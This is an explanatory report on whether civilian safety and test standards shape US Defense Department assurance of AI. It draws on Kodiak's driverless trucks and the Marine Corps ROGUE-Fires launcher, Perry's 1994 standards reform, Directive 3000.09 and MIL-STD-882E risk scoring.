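# Do civilian testing standards shape how militaries assure AI?

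## What would it mean for a civilian test standard to shape military AI?

Civilian test standards are published documents that set out how engineers should check a product before people rely on it. Cars, medical devices and aircraft software each have their own, and manufacturers must now work out how these standards apply to products that contain artificial intelligence (AI). Armed forces also buy AI, sometimes from the same companies. No treaty specifies how a military must test the AI it buys, so some of the detail could come from civilian standards by default. Whether it does depends a good deal on what counts as influence. This report focuses mainly on the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

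### A truck driver for the Marines

Kodiak AI, a California company, makes software that drives trucks. Since December 2024, an oilfield logistics firm has used the software to run trucks with nobody in the cab in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. Kodiak has also earned about $30 million from the US military for adapting the software to military vehicles. In February 2026, the Marine Corps hired the company to fit it to ROGUE-Fires, an uncrewed vehicle. According to Breaking Defense's *Kodiak AI lands Marine Corps deal to add driverless tech* (2026), ROGUE-Fires is a light tactical truck with a launcher for two anti-ship missiles on its back.

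How much of the truck testing comes along with the software?

In Robotics and Automation News (2026), Kodiak names ISO 21448 as the most relevant standard for how its civilian trucks behave. The standard covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system meets a situation it handles badly. Naming a standard as relevant is a weaker claim than being certified to it. Kodiak also runs a probabilistic risk assessment, in which its engineers estimate how often a truck meets each kind of scenario, how likely a collision then is, and how severe it would be. As an invented example, if a truck finds a stationary vehicle in its lane once every 10,000 miles and hits one in every 100,000 of them, the scenario adds one collision per billion miles. Kodiak compares such estimates with the record of human drivers. In 2020 its founder, Don Burnette, promised that the company would not deploy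 until it could show that its software was safer than an average human truck driver, as reported in FreightWaves' *Kodiak Robotics details safety profile of self-driving technology*.

The Marine Corps certainly gets the code, since Kodiak AI promised in its contract announcement to reuse the existing software and hardware interfaces. Some working habits carry over too. For an earlier Army project, Kodiak planned to start with safety drivers on board, as it does on its trucks, according to FreightWaves' *Kodiak Robotics gets $49.9M Army contract for off-road autonomy*. The risk assessment's arithmetic would work anywhere, but its inputs would not carry over, because a count of stalled cars on Texas roads doesn't show what a missile carrier will encounter on a Pacific island.

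The finished safety argument transfers least well to military use. Kodiak AI (2026) describes a single AI architecture "with a distinct safety case for each operating environment". The company had completed the case for its oilfield trucks before it started on highways, yet the highway case was 84% complete in February 2026 and still only 93% complete at the end of August. If moving from an oilfield to an interstate takes that much new work, it seems unlikely that a missile launcher could use the existing argument unchanged. The promise to outperform the average truck driver has no obvious equivalent for a vehicle that may come under fire, and the announcement of the Marine contract includes no test criteria.

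### Who writes standards, and when they bind anyone

Most of the relevant documents are consensus standards, which are technical texts that experts agree on in a private or international body. They are voluntary until a law or contract makes them compulsory. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, works through national standards bodies. SAE is a society of vehicle and aerospace engineers, RTCA writes guidance for aviation electronics, UL grew out of product safety testing, and IEEE is the electrical engineers' association. Company engineers do much of the drafting. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, calls these standards "nominally voluntary" because other institutions can later enforce them, in law or in practice.

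The most direct way for a civilian standard to shape military AI is through law. The European Union's Machinery Directive sets broad health and safety requirements, and manufacturers who follow the standards harmonised with it can more easily show that they comply. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that those standards were written for conventionally programmed software, so a maker of machinery that relies on machine learning for safety could hardly use them to show compliance.

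A regulator can also give a standard force by accepting it as proof of safety. U.S. road regulators do little of this for driverless trucks. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are government regulations, despite their name, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relies on crash reports and its power over defects and recalls. It keeps a public index of companies' safety self-assessments, including Kodiak's, but warns on its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page that a listing is not a federal endorsement. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress (2026) would add safety standards written for automated driving systems. Kodiak told investors in its annual report that no comprehensive federal framework governs driverless trucks. If a truck's maker has no legal duty to follow a standard, an army that buys the truck cannot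 take on that duty from the maker.

The remaining pressures are contracts and liability. A buyer can write any standard into a purchase contract, and the seller then owes that buyer compliance. After an accident, an injured person's lawyer can cite a published standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done. Liability is a much weaker pressure in a war zone.

A defence directive is an internal order that binds the department's own offices and applies to companies only through the contracts those offices sign. The best-known example is DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The DoD also writes technical standards, such as MIL-STD-882E on system safety, which bind suppliers through contracts too.

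### Tests, and arguments built on tests

Test and evaluation means running a system and judging the results. Militaries usually divide it into developmental testing, which helps engineers who are still building the system, and operational testing, in which ordinary users try the system under realistic conditions. Both kinds can involve verification and validation. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification meets the need. For example, a robot truck specified to keep to marked lanes may do so flawlessly and pass verification, but fail validation because the Marines need it to cross a beach.

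No quantity of tests adds up to a decision by itself. Somebody has to explain why these tests, on this route, justify removing the driver. The document that does so is a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. People call it an assurance case when it covers more than safety. Adler and Klaes use the example of a component that detects workers near a machine. A safety case built on their example might run:

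- Claim: the machine never moves while a worker is inside its area.
- Argument: an infrared camera detects every worker there, provided that clothing does not hide body heat, and each detection stops the machine.
- Evidence: records of detection trials with workers in the permitted clothing, and of stopping tests.

The argument depends heavily on the proviso in the second line. In a factory, the operator can restrict what people wear. Soldiers may wear thermal camouflage, which is designed to defeat infrared cameras, and in that case the same camera and test records no longer support the argument.

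Adler and Klaes favour safety cases for AI because traditional standards work badly for it. Those standards sort safety functions into levels by risk and use tables to prescribe measures for each level. The strictest level allows no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of common machine-learning classifiers, as of 2022, between one in ten and one in a thousand, even with good engineering. Rates have surely improved on many tasks since, but the tables also never stated how effective each measure had to be, so nobody could work out what would count as an equivalent measure for a neural network. A safety case requires the developer to argue openly that the measures are effective enough for the particular system.

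The same vocabulary has turned up inside the DoD. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the department's AI office, the non-profit MITRE and a Johns Hopkins laboratory, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. It lists possible harms to people, property, the environment, society and "mission outcomes". A civilian truck company would recognise nearly all of this, but it would not normally count harm to mission outcomes, such as a late delivery, as a safety problem.

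### Four levels of spillover

Spillover here means that a military adopts the content of a civilian standard. This can happen at four levels, and "influence" is too loose a word for it because the practical consequences differ greatly from one level to another.

1. Term. A military text adopts a civilian word along with its definition. Kapusta and colleagues take their definition of an AI system from the risk management framework of NIST, the US government's civilian standards agency.
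2. Method. Military engineers adopt a civilian way of working. Kapusta and colleagues drew on ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, among many other texts. Their framework makes risk assessment compulsory but lets the developer pick the technique.
3. Contract requirement. The supplier must comply or be in breach. The Marine Corps could, for instance, oblige Kodiak to deliver a safety case that conforms to UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. (This example is invented, as is the next.)
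4. Acceptance threshold. The authority adopts the civilian level of risk or performance as its own bar for fielding a system. The Marine Corps might refuse to field ROGUE-Fires until the software crashed less often than human drivers do.

Civilian companies publish bars of the fourth kind. Waymo (2025), the robotaxi operator, applies twelve acceptance criteria before deployment, grouped under "absence of unreasonable risk". Its rival Zoox set out to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), and checked its predictions against three million miles of driving.

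The first two levels require almost nothing of a military. An office can rewrite its glossary in an afternoon and keep fielding the same systems. A contract requirement costs money, though it may still leave open how safe a system must be. Only an acceptance threshold directly determines which systems are fielded, so a claim that civilian standards "set military norms" needs much more evidence than shared vocabulary.

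### What would count as evidence

A convincing case for spillover shows that the civilian text came first, that a military text cites or copies it, that a contract requires it, and that someone ran a different test or made a different fielding decision because of it.

Each part is weak evidence without the others. Dates alone cannot rule out coincidence. A citation can be a courtesy. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues cites more than a dozen civilian documents, but it is a proposal and binds no programme. Even a contract clause may change nothing if the supplier already worked that way for its civilian customers or if the programme office later waives the clause. The changed decision is the hardest part to find because militaries seldom publish test reports on weapons. A lack of public evidence for this last step is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen, but it is no reason to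 assume that it did.

There are also three other ways for civilian and military practice to end up looking alike.

Civilian standards and military testing may draw on the same older engineering methods. Kodiak describes probabilistic risk assessment as a technique pioneered by the nuclear and aerospace industries. If Marine Corps testers apply it to ROGUE-Fires, they could have learned it from aerospace engineering rather than from a road-vehicle standard.

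The practice may have started on the military side. Self-driving cars more or less did. DARPA, the DoD's research agency, ran the Grand Challenge races of the 2000s that launched the field, and Burnette's *Kodiak AI Technology Drives National Security* describes how development then moved from the defence industry to civilian firms. Influence still runs in both directions. Kodiak has said that off-road testing for the Army improves its highway trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Launches Autonomous Military Prototype Vehicle*. Definitions also come from both sides. Kapusta and colleagues took their definition of "AI system" from a civilian source, but took "hazard", "mishap" and "risk" from MIL-STD-882E, where risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. ISO 14971, the medical device standard, defines risk in almost the same way. The first version of the military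 standard dates from 1969, some three decades before the medical one, so anyone who attributed that definition in a defence contract to the medical device industry would probably have the direction of influence backwards.

Two groups with the same problem may instead have reached the same answer separately. Kapusta and colleagues want periodic re-testing because an AI system's performance can shift after fielding, and Kodiak keeps updating its risk assessment as new driving data arrive.

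Small, arbitrary details are the best way to tell whether a military team borrowed from a civilian standard or developed the same ideas independently. Two teams working separately are very unlikely to choose the same clause numbers, the same odd phrase in a definition, or the same cut-off in a table. A general idea such as continuous re-testing is weaker evidence of borrowing because both teams could easily have thought of it.

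### Why people speak of a backdoor

A norm comes in by the backdoor when it reaches a military through the products it buys rather than through a treaty or public defence policy. This doesn't have to be intentional or secret. Kodiak told its investors that the Pentagon increasingly prefers commercial off-the-shelf technology to products made specially for defence. A buyer with that preference gets a product whose maker has already decided what to test and when to stop testing, and those decisions stand unless the buyer sets its own terms.

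Some regard this as an opportunity. Cihon, writing about AI development in general and not weapons, argues that standards bodies already exist, already produce agreement among experts from rival countries, and can work "where national rules may fall short". Cihon lists government procurement as one way to spread a standard once it exists. This argument could easily be extended to propose that standards achieve some of what stalled arms talks have not. Cihon also acknowledges limits, noting that the leading AI laboratories were largely missing from the standards committees of 2019.

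Others see civilian standards as a way to avoid accountability. Members of ISO committees are unelected, and many work for companies with products to sell. The judgement is even less public when a firm applies its own standard. Axios cautions that a published safety case reflects the company's methodology and is not an independent certification. ROGUE-Fires, the Marine Corps's driverless missile launcher, lends some support to this worry. Public records show that Congress voted $59 million for the programme's autonomy kits for fiscal 2026, about $30 million more than the Pentagon had requested. But Kodiak declined to tell Breaking Defense even the value of its contract, and the Marine Corps and its suppliers can use such contracts to settle how well the launcher has to drive.

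## How have civilian standards entered defence procurement before?

DoD has tried replacing its own standards with civilian ones before, on a far larger scale than in any AI programme. In June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry ordered the armed forces to stop using military specifications unless they had no practical alternative. His reform is the best available evidence of what happens when a military deliberately adopts civilian standards.

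### Perry's order of preference

By the early 1990s military specifications had become something of a joke. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) blamed them for $300 hammers and 700-page contracts for chocolate-chip cookies. Perry worried more about access to technology. Commercial firms were making advances every week, and he argued that "we cannot afford the cost of a separate defense industrial sector". DoD had been trying to rely less on its own specifications for more than 20 years "with only modest success", according to GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, is Congress's auditor.)

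Perry's memo, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), set an order of preference for buying new systems, major modifications and upgrades:

1. A performance specification, which states the result the buyer needs and leaves the design to the supplier. For paint, it might state how long the coating must resist salt spray without naming the paint.
2. A non-government standard, if a performance specification is not practicable.
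3. A military specification, as a last resort and with a waiver.

The waiver had to come from the official who approves a programme's passage from one stage to the next. It could cover a single item or a whole class, for two years at most. Offices re-buying items already in the inventory needed no waiver, and the director of naval nuclear propulsion kept the power to choose standards for reactors. Perry would have preferred the government to say nothing about how a supplier did the work, so civilian standards were his second choice.

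The memo also limited which documents a contract made binding. Standards cite other standards, so one citation in a contract could bring in a long chain of them. For production contracts, Perry made the cited specifications binding, along with any documents that a product specification cited directly. Anything further down the chain became guidance unless the contract itself named it. For example, if a production contract cited a truck specification that cited UL 4600, the supplier would have to follow UL 4600 but could treat the documents cited in UL 4600 as guidance.

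Perry told the services to reduce oversight by "substituting process controls and non-government standards in place of" development or production testing, inspection and military quality systems. He reasoned that if a factory keeps its process under control, the government can check fewer of its products. He did not include operational testing among the things to be replaced. The reasoning applies less well to neural networks than to manufactured parts such as bolts, because every copy of a trained model is identical. The uncertainty is about how that model will behave in new surroundings, which good production control does little to resolve.

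### What DoD cancelled, and what came back

DoD declared the reform finished in early 2001. Officials had reviewed more than 29,000 documents, cancelled over 9,600 and closed another 8,100 to new designs, according to the Defense Standardization Program Office's *Defense Standardization Program Journal* (2001). Most of the cancelled documents were not replaced. About 3,500 were, some by civilian standards and others by performance specifications, handbooks and short descriptions of commercial items, which the government generally writes itself. Civilian standards therefore replaced at most one in eight of the documents reviewed, and probably fewer.

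A later Department of Defense guide gives a higher total, with 9,600 documents cancelled outright and another 3,500 replaced. The lower figure looks more plausible, because DoD began with roughly 30,000 military documents and the Defense Standardization Program Office still counted more than 21,000 in 2000. The Navy missed both its budget and its own deadline, and *Reforming Mil-Specs* (Lorell, Drezner and Lowell, 2001) tries to explain why.

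Some standards that the reformers had turned into handbooks later became binding again. A handbook only gives advice, so a supplier can't be in breach of it. MIL-STD-1530, which sets out the Air Force's programme for keeping aircraft structures sound, became a handbook in 1996 and a standard again in 2004. MIL-STD-881, which governs how contractors divide a project into parts for cost reporting, became a handbook in 1998 and a standard again in 2011. MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 edition of the system safety standard, restored detailed tasks that the previous edition had dropped. DoD also abolished Perry's general waiver requirement in 2005.

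The Department of Defense (DoD) made it fairly difficult to revive a cancelled standard. Under DoD's *Defense Standardization Program (DSP) Procedures* (2014), an office needs a senior official's approval to reinstate one. For certain documents from the reform, it needs approval from the Defense Standardization Council, a committee of such officials. DoD's *Defense Standardization Program* (2022) still lets offices cite a cancelled document in a contract only with a one-time waiver or a request to reinstate it.

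### The law and its exception

Congress put the preference for civilian standards into law while the reform was under way. Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use consensus standards, and the White House budget office explains how in Circular A-119, last revised in January 2016. According to the Defense Standardization Program's *Non-Government Standards* page, agencies must choose consensus standards over government-unique ones except where that would be "inconsistent with law or otherwise impractical".

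The circular uses "impractical" broadly, so an agency can reject a civilian standard that would not serve its programme's needs or would be less useful than another standard. NIST's list of such exceptions includes a federal specification for locks that protect national security information. Government testers had found that the commercial standards, including UL 768, did not give enough protection. A weapons office could make much the same argument about almost any civilian AI standard, since none of the civilian committees wrote their standards with an enemy in mind.

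Outsiders can't easily tell how often the Department of Defense uses the exception. Agencies report each year on the government-unique standards they have chosen over civilian ones, but in its report for fiscal 2025 the department listed none individually, saying that it reports "on a categorical basis".

DoD's definition of a non-government standard excludes the standards of individual companies. The law therefore gives no preference to Kodiak's safety case for its trucks or an AI laboratory's tests of its own model, however good they are.

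### From a committee's text to a contract

A civilian standard can go through a formal adoption process at DoD, which runs roughly as follows:

1. DoD engineers often help to write the standard. Policy encourages them to sit on civilian committees as "equal partners" with the private members.
2. One DoD office takes charge of the adoption and consults other interested offices. It must resolve their essential comments before it can approve the standard.
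3. The office publishes an adoption notice in ASSIST, DoD's online database of standards, with a contact for technical questions.
4. Five or ten years later, depending on the type of adoption, the office checks whether anyone still uses the standard. If nobody does, or if the civilian body has cancelled it, the office withdraws the adoption.

Adoption of a civilian standard by the DoD does not by itself bind a supplier. It serves mainly to inform other DoD offices that the standard exists and has been vetted. According to the guide that appears online as the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy*, an office can then use the standard directly in a purchase, refer to it in a government document, or reproduce parts of it there with permission. The supplier must comply once the contract cites the standard or a government document that makes it compulsory. Federal contracts have long had a standard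 clause for quality systems, with a blank where the contracting officer writes the title and date of the chosen standard.

Offices can also use a standard without adopting it, so DoD's count of 7,837 adopted standards in fiscal 2025 is an incomplete measure of use. About 950 consensus standards appear as binding references in more than 2,200 DoD documents. Adoption has stalled, since DoD already had more than 8,000 adopted standards in 2000. In fiscal 2025 it adopted 31 more, in areas such as textiles, hose fittings and metal castings. It cancelled 298 military documents that year and replaced seven of them with consensus standards.

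DoD probably knows much more about the use of standards in its weapon systems than it publishes. The Office of Systems Engineering & Architecture (2026) lists a Weapon System Impact Tool that traces which weapon systems and parts use a given standard. Searching it for UL 4600 or ISO 21448 might quickly answer part of this report's question about AI.

### Quality: from MIL-Q-9858A to ISO 9001

MIL-Q-9858A, a military specification from 1963, required defence contractors to run a documented quality programme. The government's representative at the plant could reject the programme if it wasn't working. In early 1994, a few months before Perry's memo, DoD allowed programme offices to use the ISO 9000 series instead, and in October 1996 it cancelled the specification.

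The civilian standard ISO 9001 descended from MIL-Q-9858A, the American military standard it replaced. NATO based its 1968 quality requirements largely on MIL-Q-9858A, British defence and civilian standards followed NATO's, and ISO drew on the British standard when it published ISO 9001 in 1987. American contractors who switched to ISO 9001 therefore kept much of their old system, with civilian amendments.

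The gain was mainly efficiency, because a factory that made parts for both airliners and fighters could run one quality system instead of two or more. In a follow-up memo, the Department of Defense told its offices to change all of a facility's existing contracts together, because running several government-unique systems at one site was generally inefficient.

DoD gave up some direct control in return. Under ISO 9001, no government representative has the power of rejection. Companies usually show compliance with a certificate from a private auditor, whom they pay. Aerospace manufacturers found the general standard insufficient for their products and added their own requirements, which became AS9100. Defence contracts now often cite AS9100.

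Neither MIL-Q-9858A nor ISO 9001 sets an acceptance threshold for the product. A certified company can consistently build mediocre radars if they meet the contract's specifications. On the four levels of spillover, ISO 9001 reached the level of a contract requirement, but DoD continued to set its acceptance thresholds elsewhere.

### Software: from DOD-STD-2167A to 12207

DOD-STD-2167A, issued in 1988, governed how contractors developed software for weapons. It required a long series of formal documents and reviews, which pushed contractors towards finishing each stage before starting the next, even though programmers often have to build part of a system to learn what they need to build. DoD drafted a more flexible successor, MIL-STD-498, which also replaced two other software standards.

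DoD issued MIL-STD-498 in December 1994, six months after Perry had made military standards a last resort. Jack Sheriff, posting in an online forum from a MITRE address, wrote that he had heard the Air Force and Navy were each preparing a service-wide waiver so that their offices could use it. DoD treated the standard as a stopgap and cancelled it in 1998 in favour of IEEE/EIA 12207, the American version of an international standard from 1995. Engineers had meanwhile turned much of MIL-STD-498 into a separate civilian standard.

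12207 gave defence and civilian programmers a shared description of the work, from agreeing requirements to retiring old software. A contractor could adapt it to the project and keep its usual methods. But 12207 is a framework of processes with much less ready-made detail than MIL-STD-498, which had come with 22 templates for the documents a contractor might have to deliver. A contract that said only "comply with 12207" therefore committed the contractor to very little. In the mid-2000s the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the Air Force on space programmes, wrote a fuller software standard based on the descendants of MIL-STD-498, and the Air Force's space buyers put it into contracts.

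An AI supplier that follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 today must plan how it will verify and validate its software, but it may choose its own test cases and pass marks unless the buyer specifies them.

### Commercial first, again

The current administration has revived Perry's preference, but with more emphasis on commercial products than on civilian standards. In March and April 2025 the President ordered agencies to buy commercially available products and services as far as practicable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes later changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government contracts, which now generally requires agencies to buy commercial products and services when they can.

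For three decades before the 2025 rewrite, the regulation required buyers of commercial products to rely on the supplier's existing quality system instead of government inspection and testing before delivery, unless customers in that trade normally inspected during production. The government could still check what arrived and run operational tests later, but the supplier's own checks were the default. A wider preference for commercial products brings more purchases under that kind of default.

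Newer defence orders add pressure to move faster. In May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered staff cuts at the office that oversees operational testing. In a November 2025 memo on acquisition, he called for less test oversight and simpler test requirements. In his AI memo of January 2026, he asked for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release, according to Courtney (2026) in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, notes that just getting permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months.

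As GAO and Courtney describe them, these orders don't require an office to accept a vendor's test results as proof. A DoD test manual already requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. But the January memo also sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not based in statute. The board can't waive the law that requires operational tests of major weapons before full production, but it can probably waive the manual's rule on test data. An office that wants its own evidence has to find it within the 30-day deadline or ask for a waiver.

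Procurement offices get little help in writing better testing terms for AI contracts. GAO examined 13 AI purchases across four agencies, including DoD, and found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons such as which testing terms to put in a contract. In some cases the vendor had offered the AI before the agency had a specific requirement for it. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI programme through the planning steps of DoD's software purchasing route. They found that the core guidance had weak or missing instructions on training data, when to retrain a model and declining performance. Supplementary documents fill some of the gaps, but programme offices must find and interpret them, so a busy office may well accept whatever tests the vendor already runs.

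Even then, the office needs access to the results. In a GAO report on weapons testing, Air Force testers said that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation.

### An auditor's yardstick from industry

Civilian practice can also reach the military through audits. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025, GAO-26-107009), GAO measured DoD's test policies against methods used by successful companies.

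The methods came from an earlier study, GAO's *Leading Practices* (2023). GAO staff picked 14 companies by industry rankings, awards and financial record, interviewed their product developers and let each company check the summary for accuracy. The companies included Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, SpaceX, Volkswagen and Volvo. GAO drew four practices for weapons testing from how these companies work: involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital twins (virtual copies updated with data from the real product), and keep asking users for feedback.

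For the 2025 report, GAO compared these practices with four DoD-wide policies and one from each military department. It left out guidance, which is optional. The auditors also visited three test organisations and read the plans of eight programmes, including the F-35 fighter and the Ford-class aircraft carrier. Because the eight were hand-picked, findings about them can't be generalised to all programmes. The policies reflected some of the practices for software and urgent purchases, but largely lacked them for the two routes that take most of the money, which include 79 major programmes worth about $2.3 trillion. GAO found no evidence that the eight programmes had used the practices in their testing.

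GAO made 13 recommendations. Its website lists these responses, with all 13 still open as of March 2026:

| Addressee | What GAO asked for | Response | Planned finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD's test policy offices (1–3) | Tester input into acquisition strategies; repeated testing with digital twins; agreements on user feedback | Accepted all three | End of 2026 |
| Air Force (4–6) | The same three changes | Partly accepted all three | End of 2026 |
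| Army (7–9) | The same three changes | Accepted all three | End of 2027 |
| Navy (10–12) | The same three changes | Partly accepted two; refused the user agreements | End of 2027 for two; no date for the third |
| DoD's acquisition policy office (13) | A duty on programmes to obtain and use testers' input | Accepted | January 2028 |

The report itself swaps the responses in the first two rows, with the Air Force accepting everything and DoD's test offices accepting only in part. Both versions total seven accepted, five partly accepted and one refused. GAO doesn't explain the difference, but the report gives DoD's reasons for accepting some only in part. The test offices said, for instance, that they had no authority to make acquisition officials consult testers.

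Even if GAO's four practices were fully accepted, only civilian methods would carry over into defence procurement. The practices are an auditor's summary of interviews about getting products to market quickly, and no standards committee has agreed them. They contain no figure for how reliable a weapon must be, and they cover all weapons, with or without AI.

The Navy's refusal shows how easily a borrowed practice can be weakened. The Navy said its policy already called for working with fleet operators, and GAO replied that this did not replace an agreement on continuing feedback. The Navy now plans for its test manual to recommend, but not require, that programme managers invite fleet representatives to planning meetings.

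## What do US defence rules on AI testing require, and which civilian standards do they cite?

The Navy could soften GAO's recommendation because it writes its own test manual. It has less discretion over AI in weapons, which a department-wide order covers. That order, DoD Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023, is the closest thing the United States has to a rule on how to test an autonomous weapon. A military standard for scoring risk, manuals for operational testers, and several non-binding guidebooks rank below it. If civilian standards are shaping how DoD tests AI, these documents should cite some of them.

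### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Most of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) depends on who picks the target. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once active, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. A homing missile that a crew fires at a particular ship is therefore semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself.

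The directive binds every office in DoD, from the engineers who design a weapon to the commanders who use it. It excludes cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms, and anything autonomous that isn't a weapon. The last two exclusions are large. They cover driverless supply trucks and probably also stand-alone software that searches drone footage for vehicles, even if an analyst passes its findings to a gun crew.

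ROGUE-Fires carries missiles, so it probably falls within the rules' scope. But Kodiak's driving software would not make the launcher an autonomous weapon system, because driving is not part of the definition. As long as Marines choose which ships to attack, the launcher is at most semi-autonomous.

### Two rounds of approval

Three officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

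In the first round, the officials look at designs and plans. They verify that commanders and operators will be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area, and that its design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. They also check that the programme has a test plan. In the second round, they look at test results, which must cover realistic conditions and possible enemy action. Lawyers review the weapon in both rounds.

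The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

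The two defensive exemptions also apply only to systems that attack objects, not people.

An approved weapon must go through both rounds of review again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing requirements, which are in a different section.

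Neither round sets a numerical threshold. Test plans must meet "a sufficient standard" given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and the signatories decide what is sufficient. The directive lists work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons among research priorities, and makes the research and engineering chief responsible for overseeing it. So in 2023, DoD intended to develop its own acceptance thresholds but had not yet done so.

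### Testing, and testing again

Section 3 of the directive sets testing requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a programme takes. Testers must verify and validate the hardware and software, then run realistic developmental and operational tests. They must look for emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and may appear only when the parts work together, and test repeatedly against cyberattack. If the weapon contains AI, they must confirm that the AI is robust enough to meet its design requirements and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

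The programme keeps collecting data after the first operational tests, and any later change to the system needs enough testing to show that critical safety features still work. For software, testers must use "best-available DoD means and methods", with automated tools where feasible. A civilian test method could qualify only after DoD had adopted it.

Under the directive, the amount of retesting depends partly on how an update changes a system's operating states and the permitted transitions between them. For example, a hypothetical launcher has travelling, parked and armed states, and may arm only after it has parked. If an update adds a fourth state, testers must examine how the launcher behaves in it. If an update lets the launcher go straight from travelling to armed, it changes the permitted transitions, and the operational test director may order a retest of the whole system.

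This works well for conventional software, where a programmer can list the states. But a neural network's behaviour can change a great deal without adding a new state. After retraining, the launcher would still be travelling, parked or armed, but it might be worse at telling a fishing boat from a patrol boat. Testing under the general duty to test "any further changes" would reveal that if the test set included enough fishing boats.

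Under the directive's broad definition, a weapon fails if it loses intended functionality or cannot perform as designed. Possible causes include coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard that Kodiak names, also covers unanticipated situations. This overlap is weak evidence that the directive borrowed from the standard, because the directive uses none of the standard's distinctive wording.

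Under the definition, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not getting the risk as low as possible "by never engaging targets". Such wording would look odd in a civilian standard. The duty therefore concerns unintended attacks. The directive contains little about how often other failures may happen, such as a launcher driving into a ditch. A different document mostly covers driving safety.

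### Fifteen references, all military

The directive's reference list has 15 entries, all of them DoD documents, and includes nothing from ISO, SAE, RTCA or any other civilian standards body. The only technical standard on the list is MIL-STD-882E, which the directive cites for system safety.

The other entries could cite civilian standards, but such indirect citations are a weak way to bind anyone, as Perry recognised in his 1994 memo. The directive also makes DoD officials responsible for setting test standards. The research and engineering chief oversees standards and metrics for developmental testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does the same for operational testing, and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) issues guidance on testing AI. They may consult civilian committees but don't have to.

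The 2023 text still appears to be in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that DoD should update its definitions, which would make little sense if it had just replaced them.

### How MIL-STD-882E scores a risk

MIL-STD-882E starts with a hazard and sorts it twice. Severity runs from catastrophic, which covers a death or a loss of $10 million or more, down to negligible. Probability runs from frequent to improbable, with a further level for hazards that engineers have eliminated altogether. The two together give a risk level:

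| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose a driverless launcher could reverse out of its hiding place and crush a Marine working behind it. The hazard is catastrophic because it could kill someone. Engineers estimate the chance at one in 10,000 over the vehicle's life (the estimates in this example are invented). Under the standard's sample figures, anything between one in a thousand and one in a million is "remote", so the risk is serious. The engineers then fit a separate sensor that cuts power when someone stands behind the vehicle, and the estimate drops to one in two million. That is "improbable", so the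 risk is now medium.

The standard treats software separately because engineers can rarely put a believable probability on a software fault. It sorts each software function into one of five control categories by how much the software can do on its own. In category 1, the software controls something dangerous and nothing else can intervene. In category 2, an independent safeguard has time to intervene. In category 3, something else must complete the software's command, and there are backups. Category 4 software only supplies information for safety decisions, and category 5 software has no bearing on safety.

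Severity and control category together give an index from 1 to 5, which sets how thoroughly the programme must analyse and test the software. If the launcher's software reverses the vehicle with no safeguard, it is in category 1, and because a death is possible, the index is 1. The programme must then analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. The power-cutting sensor would move the software to category 2, but the index for a catastrophic hazard would still be 1. The index changes to 2 only in category 3, and the programme then no longer has to analyse the code.

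Index 1 describes the effort required, and completing that work does not produce a failure rate. A programme that skips the work must record a high risk, which a senior official must then accept.

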